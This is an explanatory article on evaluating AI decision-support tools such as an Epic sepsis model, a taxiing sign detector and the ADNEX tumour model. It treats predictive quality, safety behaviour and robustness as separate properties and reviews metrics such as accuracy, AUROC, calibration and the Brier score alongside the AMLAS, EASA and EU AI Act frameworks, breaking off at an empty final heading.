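# Evaluating AI decision-support tools for assurance: predictive quality, safety and robustness as separate properties

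## What the three properties are and why one accuracy figure does not settle them

An AI decision-support tool produces a number, label or recommendation that informs a decision a person makes or can override. Before anyone relies on such a tool, an evaluator has to find out how well it predicts, how much harm its errors do, and whether both results still hold when the setting changes. In practice, the evidence often covers less than this. According to *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for testing tools before deployment, clinical tools usually gain clearance on one aggregate accuracy number.

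### Two tools

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, sells a model that gives every emergency and hospital patient a sepsis score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score is high enough, staff receive an alert and decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

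The aviation example, from *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), is a design for a system that warns the crew of an aircraft moving on the ground when they are close to a restricted area. A neural network processes images from a forward-facing camera, and the system issues the warning if the network detects a No Entry sign. The pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway and slow down, so the alert is a second layer of protection for when the crew is distracted.

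### The basic vocabulary

Both tools produce a score and flag a case or recommend action when that score reaches a set value, called the decision threshold. In Pai's design, the score is the number of images, out of twelve in a row, in which the network finds a sign. The tool issues an alert if the score is at least six.

An event is whatever the tool should detect, here sepsis or a No Entry sign. A missed case (a false negative) is an event the tool does not flag, and a false alarm (a false positive) is a case it flags when there is no event. Lowering the threshold generally reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. The tool's operating point is the threshold in use together with the two error rates it produces.

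Prevalence is the share of cases that are events. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right:

accuracy = (all cases − missed cases − false alarms) / all cases

Evaluators normally compute accuracy on a held-out test set, which contains cases that the developers did not use to build the tool. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls for more separation, with one data set for development, another for the developers' own tests and a third for verification.

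An accuracy figure also depends on what counts as a case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of the same Epic model, 14.5% of the patients whom the tool flagged at a threshold of 25 went on to develop sepsis. Counting individual scores instead of hospital stays lowered the figure to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Both counts are valid, but the second better reflects the workload of nurses who have to answer each alert.

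Accuracy can be misleading when events are rare, because a tool that misses every event can still score highly. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system so that the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases, and sepsis occurred in 1.8% to 6.4% of the encounters they analysed. Their published rates imply an accuracy of about 82% at the University of Michigan, 86% at Oregon Health & Science University, 93% at Emory and 95% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. A program that never raised an alert would catch no cases but would score 95.9%, 93.6%, 96.5% and 98.2% respectively.

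A tool is more accurate than one that never flags anyone only if more than half of its flags are correct, because each correct flag adds one right answer and each false alarm takes one away. At these four health systems, between 13% and 26% of flags were correct. That rate may be acceptable for a rare and deadly condition, but accuracy does not measure whether it is.

### Predictive quality, safety behaviour and robustness

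Predictive quality is how well a tool's scores separate events from non-events and match observed frequencies, regardless of the consequences of errors. A sepsis tool has it if patients who develop sepsis mostly score higher than those who do not. If the scores are probabilities, predictive quality also requires that about one in five patients with a 20% score develop sepsis. Accuracy captures little of this because, as Flores, Smith and colleagues point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), it uses only which side of the threshold each score falls on. With a threshold of 35, scores of 36 and 99 count as the same prediction.

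Safety behaviour is the harm that the tool's errors do at its operating point. An evaluator measures it by weighting errors by the harm they do and setting a limit on the dangerous ones. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but errors are seldom equally harmful. In ovarian surgery, for example, failing to refer a woman with a malignant tumour for advanced surgery is typically a worse error than referring a woman whose tumour is benign, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). Errors of the same kind can also differ in how much harm they do. Hawkins and colleagues note that a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 does much less damage than one that misreads it as 70. They add that engineers generally cannot measure a model's risk directly and have to translate it into things they can count, such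 as misses on a test set.

That translation can turn a high miss rate per image into a low one per approach. Pai's requirements let the network miss the sign in one image out of ten, but the alert needs only six detections in twelve images. If misses on successive images are independent, as Pai assumes, the system overlooks a sign about once in 20,000 approaches, well within the design limit of two in 10,000 taxi operations. If fog hid the sign for the whole approach, the misses would not be independent and the calculation would no longer apply. A missing alert also leads to harm only when the pilot overlooks the sign too. Knowing only that the network is right on 90% of images with a sign therefore gives very little idea of how dangerous the system is.

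Robustness is how far predictive quality and safety behaviour hold when the threshold, inputs, population or configuration change. An accuracy figure from one held-out test set describes one threshold and one population. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, even though every site had already tuned the model on its own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

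Published frameworks categorise these properties differently (Bellibatlu and colleagues use five dimensions), but most distinguish in some form between a tool's average performance and its behaviour when conditions change.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds or will hold. Evaluators set out those grounds in an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system has a stated property in a stated use.

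Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets specified requirements. The International Organization for Standardization's *conformity assessment* guide distinguishes it from testing, which only determines one or more characteristics of a product.

### An invented comparison

In an invented example, a hospital group tests two tools on the same 10,000 cases, of which 500 are events, a prevalence of 5%. Tool A misses 150 events and raises 250 false alarms, so it makes 400 errors and its accuracy is 96%. Tool B misses only 25 events but raises 950 false alarms, so it makes 975 errors and its accuracy is 90.25%. Tool B is less accurate than both Tool A and a tool that never flags anyone, which would be 95% accurate.

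Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 20. Tool A then does 150 × 20 + 250 = 3,250 units of harm, and tool B does 25 × 20 + 950 = 1,450. B does less than half as much harm as A, even though it makes more than twice as many errors.

The comparison depends heavily on the weight of 20. A misses 125 more events than B and raises 700 fewer false alarms, so the two tools perform equally well when one miss counts as much as 700 / 125 = 5.6 false alarms. At any lower weight, A is better. For the choice between advanced and conservative ovarian surgery, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which imply weights from 19 down to 1.5. If opinions about A and B varied that widely, two competent doctors could prefer different tools based on identical counts.

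The group then tries both tools at a second site, again with 10,000 cases and 500 events. A's results hardly change. It misses 160 events and raises 300 false alarms, for a cost of 3,500. B misses 175 events and raises 1,400 false alarms, for a cost of 4,900. A has the lower cost at this site whatever the cost ratio, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

| Invented results | Tool A | Tool B | Favours |
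|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first site | 96.0% | 90.25% | A |
| Cost, first site (one miss = 20 false alarms) | 3,250 | 1,450 | B |
| Cost, second site (one miss = 20 false alarms) | 3,500 | 4,900 | A |

A had the higher accuracy at the first site because it raised few false alarms. That figure contained no information about how either tool would perform at another site, so the later results there don't show that accuracy was the right basis for choosing A. B could just as well have kept its low miss rate at the second site.

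The counts also don't show which tool has the better scores. At the first site, Tool A might have produced B's results with a lower threshold. The results at the second site show that the tools aren't one model with two fixed thresholds, since lowering the threshold on the same scores can never increase the number of missed events. But A with a lower threshold might still match B's cost of 1,450 at the first site and stay steady at the second. Checking this requires the scores themselves, which is a good practical reason to measure predictive quality separately from the errors at one operating point.

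Accuracy can also change with prevalence. Suppose A were used at a clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 cases were events, and its error rates on events and non-events were the same as at the first site. It would miss 600 events and raise about 211 false alarms, so its accuracy would drop from 96.0% to 91.9% even though it was no worse at either kind of case. Flores and colleagues therefore warn against comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalences.

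### The order of an evaluator's work

The evaluator first chooses the properties, since that choice can decide which tool looks better. The evaluator then writes acceptance criteria, which are limits set before testing that a measured result must meet. Without them, the supplier of A could point to accuracy after the test and the supplier of B to first-site cost, and both claims would be true. The hospital group could, for example, have required that at every site a tool miss no more than 10% of events and cost no more than 4,000. In cancer screening, for instance, Hawkins and colleagues would expect limits like these to reflect how well human experts do the same task and how closely someone checks the tool's output.

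The evaluator next takes the measurements on data that was not used to develop the tool. The evaluator then tests whether the results are stable by changing the threshold and by repeating the measurements under other conditions, such as at a different hospital or in a later year. The second site in the invented example is a small test of this kind.

Tool A meets the cost limit at both sites but fails the limit on misses at both, missing 30% and 32% of events. Tool B meets both limits at the first site, where it misses 5% of events, but fails both at the second, where it misses 35%. So neither tool is acceptable under these criteria, although each won a comparison with the other.

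If a tool fails, Hawkins and colleagues allow developers to go back to the model, the data or even the requirements. Changing the requirements takes the most care. If the group relaxed its limit on misses after seeing A's results, it would need fresh data to test A against the new limit, because otherwise the limit would only reflect the results A had already produced.

The last step is to state a claim that covers only what was tested. For Tool B, the evaluator could write that at the first site, with the threshold as set, the tool missed 25 of 500 events and raised 950 false alarms, and that it met both criteria there but failed both at the second site. The evidence would not support the claim "Tool B is safe", or the claim "Tool B is 90% accurate" if a reader at the second site took it to apply there.

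## Choosing the properties: how existing frameworks divide them

Researchers, regulators and defence planners have their own lists of properties to test in a machine-learning component, and an evaluator using one of them needs to know where predictive quality, safety behaviour and robustness fit. Nearly every list includes some form of performance and robustness. The lists differ most on safety, which several leave out because they treat it as the purpose of the testing.

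### Performance and robustness as stand-ins for safety

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods for producing evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. It divides the component's life into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment, and lists the qualities an assessor should look for at each stage. A trained model should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable. Safety is the reason for collecting the evidence, not a fifth quality on that list, and it also depends on how well engineers fit the finished model into the system around it.

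Calinescu and Paterson later helped write AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. In AMLAS, only performance and robustness are compulsory. Interpretability, security and usability become safety requirements only where they affect safety.

Hawkins and colleagues define performance through quantitative metrics, such as classification accuracy or mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and true values). They define robustness as the model's ability to perform well on inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it. The difference can come from the environment, such as a flooded road, or from the system, such as a failed sensor.

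Engineers generally can't measure safety itself, so they translate safety requirements into measures of performance and robustness. In one of the AMLAS examples, the hazard is a self-driving car hitting someone at a crossing. The system's designers first require the detection component to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. They then turn this into requirements they can test. The performance requirements are that the component places the relevant feature within 5 pixels of its true position in each frame and detects people in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The robustness requirements are that it works across the expected lighting conditions and whatever the person's pose.

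None of these numbers measures collisions, so a limit of 5 pixels protects pedestrians only if the car can still avoid them with an error of that size. If that assumption is wrong, a model can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want someone to check the translation into numbers. Domain experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that obeys them exactly and see whether it operates safely.

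In AMLAS, "performance" covers both predictive quality and safety behaviour. Tool A's 96% accuracy and 30% miss rate in the invented comparison are both performance figures. Only the miss rate would serve as a safety requirement, since Hawkins and colleagues insist that these requirements concern outputs the safety assessment has identified as safety-relevant. They also warn that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. Overall performance still needs a minimum level, because a harmless tool can be useless. For example, a sepsis tool that flagged every patient would miss no cases, but staff couldn't use its alerts to tell which patients had sepsis.

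### From a model's error to a system's failure

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains why a system can be more or less safe than its model's test results suggest. Harm begins with a cause, such as too few training images of fog, that leaves a weakness in the model. A foggy scene then exposes the weakness, and the model makes an error. The error becomes a failure only if the rest of the system doesn't compensate for it and it could lead to an unsafe action.

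The pattern of errors therefore matters as well as their number. The taxiing alert, for example, could tolerate scattered misses but not misses throughout an approach in fog. Burton adds that false negatives may be harder to detect in later processing than false positives, even though false negatives can be more dangerous. A model that makes more errors in total can then be the better choice if the extra errors are scattered false alarms. Burton concludes that common summary measures of overall performance are of limited use for safety.

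Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract. For every input that meets a set of assumptions A about the operating conditions, the output must satisfy a set of guarantees G:

for every input i: if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) is true

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i. Nobody can check every possible input, so the practical version sets a minimum probability, the acceptance criterion (AC):

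probability that G holds, given that A holds ≥ AC

An evaluator estimates the left-hand side by calculating how often the guarantees hold among the test inputs that meet the assumptions. The estimate depends on the mix of test inputs. For example, a hypothetical sign detector fails on 9 of 9,000 clear images and 50 of 1,000 foggy images. It succeeds on 99.41% of all images, which meets a 99% criterion. At an airport where 30% of images are foggy, the same failure rates give 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57% failures. The success rate falls to 98.43%, so the same detector no longer meets the criterion. Burton accepts that nobody knows the true mix for complex environments such as roads, so a measured failure rate there is always an approximation.

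The guarantees can include limits on error rates, robustness to small changes in the input, and calibration, meaning that detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Robustness is one of several model properties here and is defined more narrowly than in AMLAS. Tests of these properties are one of Burton's four kinds of evidence. The others are the measured failure rate of the whole machine-learning system, the effectiveness of safeguards that act during operation, and improvements to the design, such as better training data or a smaller operating area. Burton expects that one kind alone will usually not be convincing. Even with all four, an assessor still has to infer that the system will fail rarely enough in use, a step Burton calls a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible.

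### Aviation, defence and EU law

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats safety assessment as part of analysing the application and addresses the development and verification of the model separately, under "learning assurance". The paper covers AI that assists people, which includes most decision-support tools, and AI that works in a team with them.

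EASA's (2026) paper for a conference of aviation authorities follows the same division. It suggests that regulators ask how an applicant verified the model's performance, generalisation and robustness. Generalisation is the ability to give accurate outputs on data outside the training set. The paper suggests a separate question about the risk the system introduces and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. Safety also affects how much evidence an applicant needs. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposed rules, EASA describes the level of safety impact as one criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements.

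EASA has published newer documents since the 2024 paper, but none had become final rules by September 2026. Its first regulatory proposal on AI appeared in November 2025, and EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and operations where the human user may be remote or absent.

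The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), published by the European Defence Agency, has a much longer list of more than 40 properties. It lists accuracy, generalisation, stability, reliability, robustness and "model correctness" separately, though some properties overlap. The suggested measures for reliability include calibration and resistance to inputs altered to fool the model, so one good result on altered inputs could count towards both reliability and robustness.

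The list also has a group called "Safety Properties", which includes the AI's protection against tampering and misuse, its autonomy, its certification and the sovereignty of member states. None of these properties measures harm, such as how often the tool's errors hurt people, and the working group gives no metric for any of them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article sets no metrics or acceptable values. Other parts of the Act address harm. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and Article 9 requires providers to manage that risk. Article 14 covers human oversight.

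The Act leaves the technical detail to standards, many of which come from ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards. Tamponi and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 25059 defines performance as how well an AI system performs its intended tasks. A technical report on neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". The TAID group takes almost the same wording from ISO/IEC 22989. No tool could meet this condition if it were read literally, and a finite test couldn't confirm it.

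| Framework | Properties named | Where safety sits |
|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable (for the trained model) | The purpose of all the evidence |
| AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues | Performance and robustness, plus others where they affect safety | System requirements, which engineers translate into model requirements |
| Burton | Error rates and their distribution, robustness, calibration and others | The failure rate of the machine-learning system, inferred from several kinds of evidence |
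| EASA | Performance, generalisation, robustness | A separate safety assessment |
| TAID Working Group | More than 40, including accuracy, robustness and model correctness | A group of its own, with no measure of harm |
| EU AI Act, as Tamponi and colleagues describe it | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Article 15) | Risk management (Article 9) |

### Whether safety belongs to the tool or to the system

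None of these frameworks treats the harm caused by a tool's errors as a separate property alongside performance and robustness. Whether they should depends on what safety is, which is disputed. One view is that safety is a third measurable property, calculated by weighting the tool's errors by the harm they cause. The other is that safety is a claim about a whole system in its setting, and that measurements of the model can only support that claim.

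The first reason to measure harm separately is that a performance report can easily leave it out. Tool A's supplier could truthfully report the tool's higher accuracy at the first site without mentioning that, on the original weights, it did more than twice as much harm as Tool B. If harm has its own heading, its own number and a limit set in advance, readers can easily see when it has been omitted.

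In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat reliability claims as being about the probability of failures, and safety claims as being about the failures that are relevant to safety. Both need the same statistical reasoning. Dong and colleagues start with a safety target for the whole system, and suggest that an acceptable target should require at least the safety of a comparable system without AI, or of a human. They break this target down with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. This produces a requirement for the component, expressed as a probability of misclassification on a random input. The component can pass or fail this requirement, although the requirement comes from an analysis of the system.

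In practice, a hospital choosing between two tools for the same ward would use either one with the same patients and staff, so a difference in cost mostly reflects the tools.

The case for the second view is that the same errors can do much more harm in one place than in another. Hawkins and colleagues hold that safety considerations are "only meaningful once scoped within the wider system and operational context". They ask engineers to account for people who can step in when the model fails, and for automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In one of their examples, tools that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity.

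Tool B's results at the first site show how much can depend on the staff. It correctly flagged 475 events, but two-thirds of its alerts were wrong. If staff tire of the false alerts and dismiss one alert in ten without looking, about 48 correctly flagged patients go without treatment, nearly twice as many as the 25 the tool missed. At a hospital where the tool makes the same number of errors but staff dismiss only one alert in a hundred, about five do.

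The cost of a miss depends on the staff as well. Suppose an untreated event does 100 units of harm, and staff notice 80% of the events that the tool misses in time to prevent the harm. The average miss then costs 20 units, the weight used in the original comparison. If a ward with closer monitoring notices 95%, the average miss costs only 5. Tool A's total becomes 150 × 5 + 250 = 1,000 and Tool B's becomes 25 × 5 + 950 = 1,075, so A is now the less harmful tool. Its advantage comes entirely from the nurses. (The calculation assumes that staff are equally good at spotting either tool's misses. If the cases that fool a tool also tend to fool people, 95% is too optimistic.)

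EASA's approach to tools used by approved aviation organisations fits this view. EASA says a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk. The same software could therefore need qualification for one use but not for another.

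On the second view, a cost-weighted measurement is still useful as an estimate of the average harm to expect from the tool's errors, given the error rates and prevalence in the test, the stated weights and an assumed response from the people involved. In Burton's chain, it starts from the model's errors and weights them by the harm that usually follows. It leaves out harm that occurs without a tool error, such as when a correct alert arrives too late or staff ignore it. It can also hide dangerous patterns, because ten misses in a row add up to the same total as ten scattered misses.

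The second view is more convincing about the word "safe". If safety were a property of the tool alone, changing only the monitoring on the ward would not reverse the ranking of A and B. The tool's errors still need to be measured, because a safety argument for the whole ward depends on how often the tool misses events and how much harm those misses cause. AMLAS itself ends with requirements on countable errors. An evaluator can measure safety behaviour separately and record the assumptions about staff next to the weights. If Tool B meets its harm limit, the result supports the claim that its errors cause no more harm than the limit allows under those assumptions. The assurance case for the whole system has to address whether the ward is safe with Tool B.

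### Fixing the definitions before the test

Almost every framework includes robustness, but their definitions differ enough to change the verdict on a tool. Tool B missed 5% of events at the first site and 35% at the second. Suppose its supplier also runs a noise test, changing the laboratory values in all 10,000 first-site records by about the measuring equipment's margin of error. Only 40 cases, or 0.4%, cross the decision threshold.

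Burton defines robustness in terms of slight changes in the input, so the supplier can cite the noise test and call Tool B robust. Under AMLAS, the second-site result counts heavily against the tool, because Hawkins and colleagues include differences between patients among the variations that robustness requirements can cover. The TAID Working Group might not treat that result as a robustness problem at all. Its list defines "model correctness" as maintaining performance under normal conditions within the tool's intended operating domain. If the second hospital is an ordinary place to use the tool, Tool B has a correctness problem there, and whether it is robust remains an open question.

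The choice of measure also matters. The TAID group suggests accuracy as the measure of model correctness, but Tool B's accuracy fell only from 90.25% to 84.25% while its miss rate rose sevenfold. Tamponi and colleagues want evaluators to specify both which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. They also note that people in computer vision have used "robustness" even for plain performance on a held-out test set, so a supplier could cite precedent for submitting an ordinary accuracy figure as evidence of robustness.

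Tool A's miss rate was stable but bad, at 30% and 32%. It did well if robustness means keeping the same level of performance, but failed at both sites if it means staying within the hospital group's limit of 10%.

More data can't settle such disputes, because the parties agree on the results and differ only on what the word means. The evaluator should therefore write down the definition, the measure, the conditions and the largest acceptable change along with the other acceptance criteria. None of the definitions above mentions the decision threshold by name, so an evaluator who wants robustness to include changes to the threshold has to say so.

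For the two hospitals, the group could have defined a tool as robust if its miss rate at the second site, with the threshold unchanged, is no more than five percentage points above its rate at the first. Tool A would pass, with a rise of two points, and Tool B would fail, with a rise of 30. The 10% limit on misses would remain a separate criterion for safety behaviour.

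## Measuring predictive quality

A tool can rank patients correctly and still give very inaccurate probabilities. Evaluators therefore measure discrimination (how well the tool ranks patients) separately from calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies).

Van Calster and colleagues measured both for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients, and Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women from a later study, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

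### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of events that a tool catches against the share of non-events that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event:

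AUROC = pairs in which the event has the higher score / (number of events × number of non-events)

The AUROC is the share of pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour in which the malignant tumour has the higher score, with a tie counting as half a pair. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The ADNEX data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 such pairs. The malignant tumour had the higher score in about 91% of them, so the AUROC was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93).

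The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide whether a patient needs advanced surgery. No probability from the rescaled model could exceed 1%, so no patient would reach that threshold, even a woman who almost certainly had cancer.

In an invented example, a tool assigns event probabilities of 60% and 12% to two patients who have the event, and 20%, 5% and 3% to three who don't. It ranks the patient with the event higher in five of the six possible pairings with a patient without it, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. At a 10% threshold, the tool flags both patients with the event and one without. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the highest probability is then 0.6%, so the tool flags nobody at the same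 threshold.

### Calibration

The simplest check on calibration compares totals:

observed-to-expected ratio = number of events / sum of the predicted probabilities

ADNEX's predicted probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, so the ratio of observed to predicted tumours was 1.23. ADNEX therefore underestimated risk on average.

A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a tool gives half its patients a 5% risk and the other half 35%, but the events occur in 15% and 25% of them. Both the average prediction and the event rate are 20%, so the ratio is exactly 1, although the tool is wrong about everyone. Its predictions are too extreme. The calibration slope detects this problem. To calculate it, an evaluator fits a logistic regression to the outcomes:

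log odds of an event = a + b × log odds of the prediction

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and b is the slope. Predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too close to the average if it is above 1. The invented tool has a slope of about 0.27. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of its predictions was about right even though they were too low overall.

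Both numbers can look good when a tool overestimates risk in one range and underestimates it in another. A calibration plot shows where the errors are. It plots the observed share of events against predicted probability, and a well-calibrated tool's curve follows the diagonal. To draw it, evaluators either sort patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or fit a smooth curve. Grouping can put patients with very different predictions together, and the plot's appearance depends on the group boundaries. The ADNEX curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk across nearly the whole range.

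The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a grouped calibration plot to one number, the average gap between prediction and outcome. ADNEX had an ECE of 0.09, which doesn't show whether its predictions were too high or too low. Significance tests are even less informative, because a badly calibrated tool can easily show no significant miscalibration in a small study, and miscalibration too slight to matter can be significant in a very large one.

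A tool can have a perfect calibration plot and still be useless. If 20% of patients have an event and the tool gives everyone a 20% risk, its predictions match the observed frequency but don't distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Opposite errors in different subgroups can also cancel out in a plot for all patients, so Van Calster and colleagues drew separate plots for women before and after menopause. Correct probabilities for every combination of patient characteristics would be a much stronger result, but they consider it unachievable in practice.

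### Overall scores

Two common scores depend on both discrimination and calibration. With p as the predicted probability and y as 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, they are:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = −average of [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. The main difference is that log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a patient has an event, a prediction of 10% adds 0.81 to the Brier total, and a prediction of 1% adds only slightly more, 0.98. The same predictions add 2.3 and 4.6 to the log loss total, and a prediction of 0% makes it infinite.

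Neither score means much without the prevalence. A tool that predicts the prevalence as every patient's risk has a Brier score of prevalence × (1 − prevalence), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the event and about 0.01 when 1% do. A score of 0.05 would be excellent at 50% prevalence but much worse than this uninformative tool's score at 1%. Evaluators can correct for this with the scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the tool's score to the uninformative tool's score. A scaled score of 0 is no better than predicting the prevalence, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.133 and a scaled score of 0.47.

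The five invented patients show how the measures disagree:

| Five invented patients | Original tool | Probabilities divided by 100 | Everyone given 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 2.0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.397 | 0.240 |
| Log loss | 0.59 | 2.37 | 0.67 |
| Patients flagged at 10% | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The original tool has the best Brier score and log loss, although it predicts only half as many events as occur. An overall score can't show whether a tool ranks patients poorly or predicts risks that are too high or too low overall. Developers can often correct the level of risk with a simple formula, but improving the ranking usually requires better information about the patients.

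### Two tests for a measure

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025; first released as a preprint) applies two tests to each of 32 performance measures for medical tools that predict whether an event will occur.

The first is whether the measure is proper, meaning that no wrong model can beat the true probabilities in expectation. The Brier score passes. If a patient's true risk is q and the tool predicts p, the expected contribution to the score is

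q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the tool, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so any wrong prediction makes the expected score worse. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. AUROC is only semi-proper, because a wrong model can score as well as the true one, as it does when all the true model's probabilities are divided by 100.

For most decision thresholds, accuracy can favour a model with wrong probabilities over one with correct probabilities. If a patient's true risk is 20% and the threshold is 10%, a model with the correct probability flags her and has a 20% chance of being right. A model that wrongly puts her risk at 5% doesn't flag her and has an 80% chance of being right, so its expected accuracy is higher. The same happens for any patient whose true risk is between 10% and 50% if a model wrongly puts it below 10%. Accuracy counts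 a miss and a false alarm equally, but these patients are flagged because a miss is worse.

A distorted model can score much higher on accuracy than the true probabilities. In the preprint, Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets of 1,000 people each, with a prevalence of about 30% and a threshold of 10%. The true probabilities had an accuracy of 41%. A deliberately distorted model, which predicted fewer than half of the events that occurred, had an accuracy of 71%. It also had a higher F1 and a higher Matthews coefficient, two measures that researchers often recommend in place of accuracy. Its Brier score was worse than that of the true probabilities, and very slightly worse than that of predicting the prevalence for everyone.

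The second test is whether a measure has a clear purpose. It should either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for how much each kind of error matters. AUROC passes because it describes only statistical performance. Net benefit, which subtracts a weighted share of false positives from the share of true positives, passes because its weight comes from the decision threshold. A measure fails if it weights kinds of error differently without justification.

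Seventeen of the 32 measures pass both tests, 14 pass one, and F1 passes neither. Every measure based on counts of right and wrong classifications is improper unless the threshold is 0.5 or equal to the prevalence, and doctors would seldom choose either value. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for events and non-events.

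Some of the preprint's classifications are debatable. For example, it classes expected calibration error (ECE) as strictly proper, but a tool that predicts the true prevalence for everyone would have an ECE of about zero, as would the true model. This doesn't affect the main division, because such a tool would only tie with the true model, not beat it.

### Why recalibration made ADNEX less accurate

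Because ADNEX underestimated risk, Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it. They fitted the regression that gives the calibration slope and used its output as the new probabilities. This changed the level and spread of the predictions but kept the patients in the same order of predicted risk.

| ADNEX on 894 women | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
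| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 at a 10% threshold | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Matthews coefficient at a 10% threshold | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Every strictly proper measure improved after recalibration, but most of the improper summary measures of classification got worse because many women whose predicted risk had been just below the 10% threshold were now above it. ADNEX's log odds were too low by about 0.81 on average, and adding that amount raises a prediction of 5% to 10.6%.

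Most of these women had benign tumours. The published rates imply that the recalibrated model caught about 13 more malignant tumours but raised about 105 more false alarms, so it made about 92 more errors. However, a 10% threshold implies that missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, catching 13 more malignant tumours is worth 117 false alarms, so recalibration slightly improved the model. An evaluator who compared the two versions on accuracy would still choose the original, whose probabilities were wrong.

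Van Calster and colleagues' results show that accuracy can fall by ten percentage points when the probabilities move closer to the observed frequencies. They fitted and tested the correction on the same women, which guaranteed a ratio and slope of 1, so the results don't show how well the recalibrated model would do with new patients.

### Measures for rare events

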